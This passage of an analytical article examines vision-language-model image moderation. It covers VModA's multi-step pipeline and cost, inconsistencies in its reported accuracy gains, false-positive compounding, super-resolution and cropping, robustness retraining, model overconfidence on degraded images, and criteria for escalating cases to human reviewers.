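4. The VLM judges the whole image. It answers ten times at a temperature of 1, and a language model combines the answers into one verdict, ignoring refusals.
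5. The VLM judges each boxed region in the same way. It sees the whole image with the region marked, next to an enlarged copy of the region.
6. If no check has found a violation, the VLM describes the objects in the image, then their actions, then any symbolism. It judges the image again after each description.
7. The language model gives a final verdict based on the text and the three descriptions.

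The system flags the image if any one of these checks reports a violation.

Step 5 addresses small and peripheral content. In one example, it found bullying that the commercial services had missed at the edge of a surveillance frame. The VLM also receives the whole image because, when given only the crop, it tended to guess what lay outside it.

*VModA* reports no running time or price, but its description allows a rough count. The table gives this count for a harmless photo with five regions and no text.

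| Step | VLM answers | Language model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Look for text | 1 | 0 |
| Judge the whole image | 10 | 1 |
| Judge five regions | 50 | 5 |
| Write three descriptions | 3 | 0 |
| Judge after each description | 30 | 3 |
| Give the final verdict | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 94 | 10 |

Refusals during the description step would add more. Xu and colleagues claim that their guard model, SafeVision, handles an image in under 100 milliseconds. At 100 milliseconds each, 94 answers in a row would take more than nine seconds, although a platform could run many of them in parallel.

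Checking may stop at step 3 or 4 for a harmful photo, but a harmless one goes through every step. Most uploads are harmless, so most images need the full amount of processing.

Some operators limit this expense with a cascade, in which a cheap classifier examines everything and sends only some items to a larger model. In *Filter-And-Refine*, Wang, Shi and colleagues propose a cascade for industrial video moderation because large multimodal models cost so much to run. However, the larger model can't catch harmful items that the first stage doesn't send to it. If the cheap classifier labels a blurred photo with a small emblem as safe, the larger model never zooms in on it.

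### Where the reported gains come from

*VModA* claims in its abstract an accuracy improvement of up to 54.3%. This is the difference in percentage points between the GPT-4o version's 95.0% and the 40.7% of Sightengine, a commercial service, on the school-bullying frames described earlier. That set has no harmless frames, so accuracy on it is the same as recall. The 300 frames come from only 15 videos, so the result is less certain than it would be with 300 separate photos.

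Much of the gap comes from the bullying rule, which only the VLMs received. When the researchers replaced it with a general rule about violence, the GPT-4o version's recall fell from 95.0% to 67.8%. Recall fell to 36.3% for the MiniCPM-V version and 38.3% for the LLaVA version, both below Sightengine's. The zooming and repeated answers stayed the same, so they can't explain most of the advantage.

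The pornography test is fairer because half of its 2,000 images are harmless. The MiniCPM-V version classified 96.2% of the images correctly and Microsoft's Azure service 95.2%, a difference of 20 images. Their recall was 99.7% and 96.9% respectively, and their implied false-positive rates were both about 7%.

The GPT-4o version supposedly did best, with 98.5% accuracy, but its row is inconsistent. Its precision and recall are both 96.7%. On this set, that means 33 missed images and 33 false alarms:

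1 − (33 + 33) ÷ 2,000 = 96.7%

The stated accuracy would allow only 30 errors in total. Sightengine's stated accuracy of 91.9%, by contrast, is lower than the roughly 94.4% implied by its precision and recall. Small differences between the systems are therefore unreliable.

*VModA* also asked the same VLMs directly whether the images broke the rule. The last column below is calculated from the share of errors that were refusals.

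| VLM | Accuracy when asked directly | Accuracy with the full method | Points lost to refusals when asked directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-VL | 49.2% | 90.9% | 36 |
| MiniCPM-V | 49.0% | 96.2% | 39 |
| LLaVA | 89.6% | 90.2% | less than 0.1 |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 98.5% (as stated) | 0 |

The two models with the largest gains had refused most often. Up to 39 points of MiniCPM-V's 47-point gain could come from answering instead of refusing, which has little to do with seeing small details. LLaVA gained almost nothing overall, as its precision rose but its recall fell from 97.9% to 87.7%.

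*VModA* reports the share of detections made at each step, but it does not include an ablation, a test that removes one component at a time to show which ones matter. On memes, the description steps and final verdict accounted for 27.8% to 88.8% of detections, depending on the dataset and VLM. These shares depend on the order of the steps, because each step receives only the images that earlier steps did not flag, and they exclude false alarms. The contribution of super-resolution is unknown because it gives no verdict of its own.

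### The price of flagging on any alarm

In the example above, the photo with five regions receives ten separate verdicts. Suppose that each check wrongly flags 2% of harmless images and that their errors are independent. The share of harmless images that at least one check flags is:

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%

The calculation only illustrates the risk. Real checks are correlated because they use the same VLM on parts of the same picture. The combined rate would stay at 2% if all ten made exactly the same mistakes and rise to 20% if their mistakes never overlapped.

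A cluttered picture is more likely to trigger a false alarm because it has more regions to check. If a picture with 20 regions goes through 25 independent checks, each with a 2% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. To keep the combined rate at 2% with ten independent checks, each would need a rate of about 0.2%, and such strict checks would probably miss more harm.

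When harm is rare, even a moderate false-positive rate can make most flags wrong. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), human reviewers judged 2.7% of random posts on the social network Bluesky unsafe. A million such posts would include 27,000 unsafe ones and 973,000 safe ones. A classifier with an 18% false-positive rate would wrongly flag about 175,000 of the safe posts. Even if it caught every unsafe post, only about 13% of its flags would be correct.

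*VModA* offers some evidence of the actual rate from its test on protest photos with violence scores from 0 to 1. Its four versions flagged 8% to 30% of the photos with a score of 0, compared with 0% to 4% for the commercial services. Some of these flags were reasonable, because the photos contained aggressive words or symbols that the scores did not reflect. In return, the four versions flagged at least 81% of photos in every group scoring 0.6 or higher, while the services flagged 23% to 57%.

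Careful prompts and combined answers may reduce some of the failures. When asked directly, DeepSeek-VL classified 82% of the least violent photos as violent, often on the grounds that protests can lead to conflict. With the full method, it flagged 20% of them.

Results were less favorable in a field test on 817 memes from the website Memedroid. The MiniCPM-V and GPT-4o versions both flagged the same 337 violations, and people confirmed 259 of them as hateful. Nearly a quarter of the joint flags were therefore wrong, even though the researchers had found the memes by searching for sensitive words, which should make harm more common than on the site as a whole.

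### Enlarging, zooming in and shrinking

Enlarging an image can't recover information that the file no longer contains. Suppose an operator shrinks the earlier 2,048-pixel photo to 336 pixels, which leaves the 60-pixel symbol 10 pixels wide. Super-resolution can make the symbol 60 pixels wide again, but the added detail is guesswork based on other pictures. It might turn a hate emblem into a harmless ornament, or a smudge into a hate emblem.

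Super-resolution may also make the VLM more confident in a wrong guess. A simple check is to compare misses and false alarms on the same images with and without it. Reviewers should see the original of any flagged image too, because invented details can look as convincing as real ones.

Cropping from the original upload is safer because the extra detail is real, but a crop loses context, such as the display case around an emblem. *The Illusion of Grounding* (2026) found that the accuracy of four open VLMs declined gradually under moderate blur but fell sharply under heavy blur and with small crops. The study didn't test moderation, but its result supports showing the region and the whole image together.

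In the CamHarmTI tests, shrinking the picture helped untrained models read the hidden words discussed earlier, whereas *VModA* enlarges every picture before checking it. A system that has to find both small emblems and large hidden words may therefore need enlarged regions, the original image and a reduced copy. The same reduction won't suit every model, and each extra view adds another chance of a false alarm.

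### Training on altered images

Another remedy is to train the classifier on damaged images. Aggarwal, Mathew and colleagues (2023), in *HateProof*, tried this on hateful-meme classifiers that predate today's VLMs. They tested three classifiers on three sets of memes with nine simple alterations to the text, the picture or both. Accuracy fell by different amounts across the sets, then they retrained one classifier, UNITER, in two ways:

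- Contrastive learning taught it to represent a meme and an altered copy of it similarly.
- Adversarial training added small disturbances to its internal representations of the picture and text.

They also averaged the predictions of the two retrained versions. The table shows how much this averaging reduced the mean percentage loss of macro-F1 across the nine alterations.

| Memes | Loss before retraining | Loss after retraining |
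|---|---|---|
| Facebook's hateful memes | 0.8% | 0% |
| COVID-19 and US politics | 9.9% | 9.1% |
| Misogyny (the MAMI set) | 3.0% | 5.3% |

Retraining fully restored performance only where the loss had been small. On the COVID-19 and politics memes, it recovered less than a tenth of the loss. On the MAMI set, it reduced performance further. For two of the nine alterations, it did not help on any set.

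Aggarwal and colleagues suggest that MAMI's images were already so poor that the classifier could learn nothing from further damage to them. That would be a serious limit for a platform with many low-quality uploads. But the datasets also differ in subject, and the study didn't test the explanation by degrading a dataset with better images. It reports the retrained classifier's results only on altered memes, so the effect of retraining on clean ones is unknown.

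The researchers describe the test alterations as new to the model, but some resemble the blur and random noise used in contrastive learning. The gains may therefore be smaller for damage unlike any used in training.

Training can work much better when the weakness is specific and the image contains the needed information, as when CamHarmTI retrained the vision encoder to read hidden words. Training against surface cues, as in PURGE, doesn't restore detail that the encoder didn't record.

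### Can a model tell that it can't see?

A model that could detect when an image was too poor to judge could pass the case to a person. The simplest way to try this is to ask the model how confident it is. In *Know What You do not Know*, Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2025) asked GPT-4V, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus, all since replaced, for their confidence when answering questions about ordinary pictures. They had degraded the pictures with noise, blur and JPEG compression at five strengths.

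As the images got worse, accuracy fell faster than stated confidence, which mostly stayed between 80% and 100%. In one example, GPT-4V correctly identified a tag on a sheep's ear with 95% confidence. When noise was added to the image, it answered that there was nothing unusual on the sheep, again with 95% confidence.

The study measured this with expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. If a model gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and 60 are correct, the error is 30 points. On the harder questions, the error rose with all three kinds of damage for all three models. But the main tests used only 36 easy and 29 hard questions, so one answer changed accuracy by about 3 points.

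When models refused to answer questions about very distorted images, their calibration error sometimes fell, because the researchers left refusals out of the calculation. The study gives another reason not to count refusals as detections. None of the pictures was explicit, but Gemini refused eight times on safety grounds, probably because it mistook heavy distortion for explicit content.

A model's internal confidence, the probability it assigns to its answer, is an alternative to the confidence it states. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) states that either measure is usable only if it falls when the evidence gets worse. Otherwise, a threshold that works on clear images will let through wrong answers on poor ones.

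Fauzan and Surya (2026), in *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, tested five open models of 2 to 5 billion parameters. They added simulated fog to 1,000 photos and asked what object was inside a red box, with four possible answers. In the thickest fog, accuracy was about 25%, the level of guessing, but four of the models still had an average internal confidence of 68% to 84% and a stated confidence of 61% to 100%.

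Accuracy lost half of its advantage over guessing when visibility fell to between 12 and 16 meters. For those four models, confidence still hadn't fallen halfway to the guessing level at 2 meters, the thickest fog tested.

Letting the models decline to answer worked better. When the answers included "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide," the models began choosing it at slightly better visibility than the level at which accuracy collapsed. When the option was "I don't know" instead, one model began choosing it too late. An operator can apply this with little effort by adding a third verdict that specifies poor image quality.

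But the red box made the test easier than moderation by showing the model where to look. Without a box, a moderation model can miss a blurred emblem entirely and so not report that the image is unclear. The marked objects were also larger, each filling at least 3% of the photo, compared with 0.11% for the 60-pixel symbol.

Other 2026 results are more favorable to internal confidence. According to Fauzan and Surya's summary, *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) found that the models' stated confidence barely changed when images were degraded, but their internal confidence could still help detect errors.

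*Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (Kim and Moon, 2026) tested 27 open and 6 commercial models, including GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.5. A model's average internal confidence on a few unlabelled questions tracked how much accuracy it lost at lower resolution. The confidence it stated after each answer tracked that loss only weakly.

These findings are compatible with Fauzan and Surya's, because a model's confidence can be far too high overall and still be lower on wrong answers than on right ones, which helps rank them. An operator would then have to set the threshold using degraded images. That won't work for every model. Erol found that a compressed Qwen2.5-VL-7B had an internal confidence near 99.9% on almost all its answers to ordinary questions, so no threshold could separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

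Models' own predictions of how much blur will reduce their performance are also unreliable, though not always because of overconfidence. In Kim and Moon's tests, 23 of 25 open models overestimated the drop. The average drop measured in other models was a better guide than nearly every model's own prediction. The commercial models predicted their drops better than the open ones did, but no better than that average.

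### Which cases should go to people?

A fixed rule could send a reviewer every image smaller than a set limit, such as Alibaba Cloud's recommended minimum of 200 by 200 pixels. But a large image can be badly blurred, and every image would pass the rule after super-resolution. The operator should apply the rule to the original dimensions and combine it with a measure of blur that the operator has tested against the model's errors.

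Disagreement between repeated answers is another signal that a case may need human review. *VModA* collects ten answers to each question but combines them into one verdict, so it doesn't use a close split to call for human review. *Knowing When to Escalate* (Wawer and Chudziak, 2026) tested such signals on 1,000 written comments, some of them hateful. It had GPT-5.4 Nano judge the comments from five viewpoints, such as preventing harm or protecting free expression, and compared the verdicts and reasons.

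Three methods were used to identify the comments on which people disagreed most. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, stated confidence scored 0.61 and agreement among ten answers scored 0.64. A method that also compared the reasons given in the answers scored 0.72. It counted similar reasons with different verdicts as a sign that the case depended on values.

This is useful for contested comments but may fail for poor images. If the vision encoder loses a small emblem, all five viewpoints will receive the same incomplete picture and may agree that it is safe, so a stable verdict could still be wrong. The study also measured disagreement among people, which is different from model error.

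Review capacity limits how often any system can abstain. Suppose a platform receives 10,000 blurred posts, 2.7% of them unsafe, as in the Bluesky sample, and the model sends a quarter of the safe posts and a quarter of the unsafe ones to human reviewers. The reviewers would get 2,500 posts, only about 68 of them unsafe. Picking a quarter of the posts at random would give the same result, so abstention is worth the reviewers' time only if it selects posts the model would otherwise misclassify.

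Reviewers also need the original upload at full size, because a person who receives the same 336-pixel copy as the model may be unable to read the emblem either. If the original is unreadable too, the platform needs a rule for handling images that nobody can judge.
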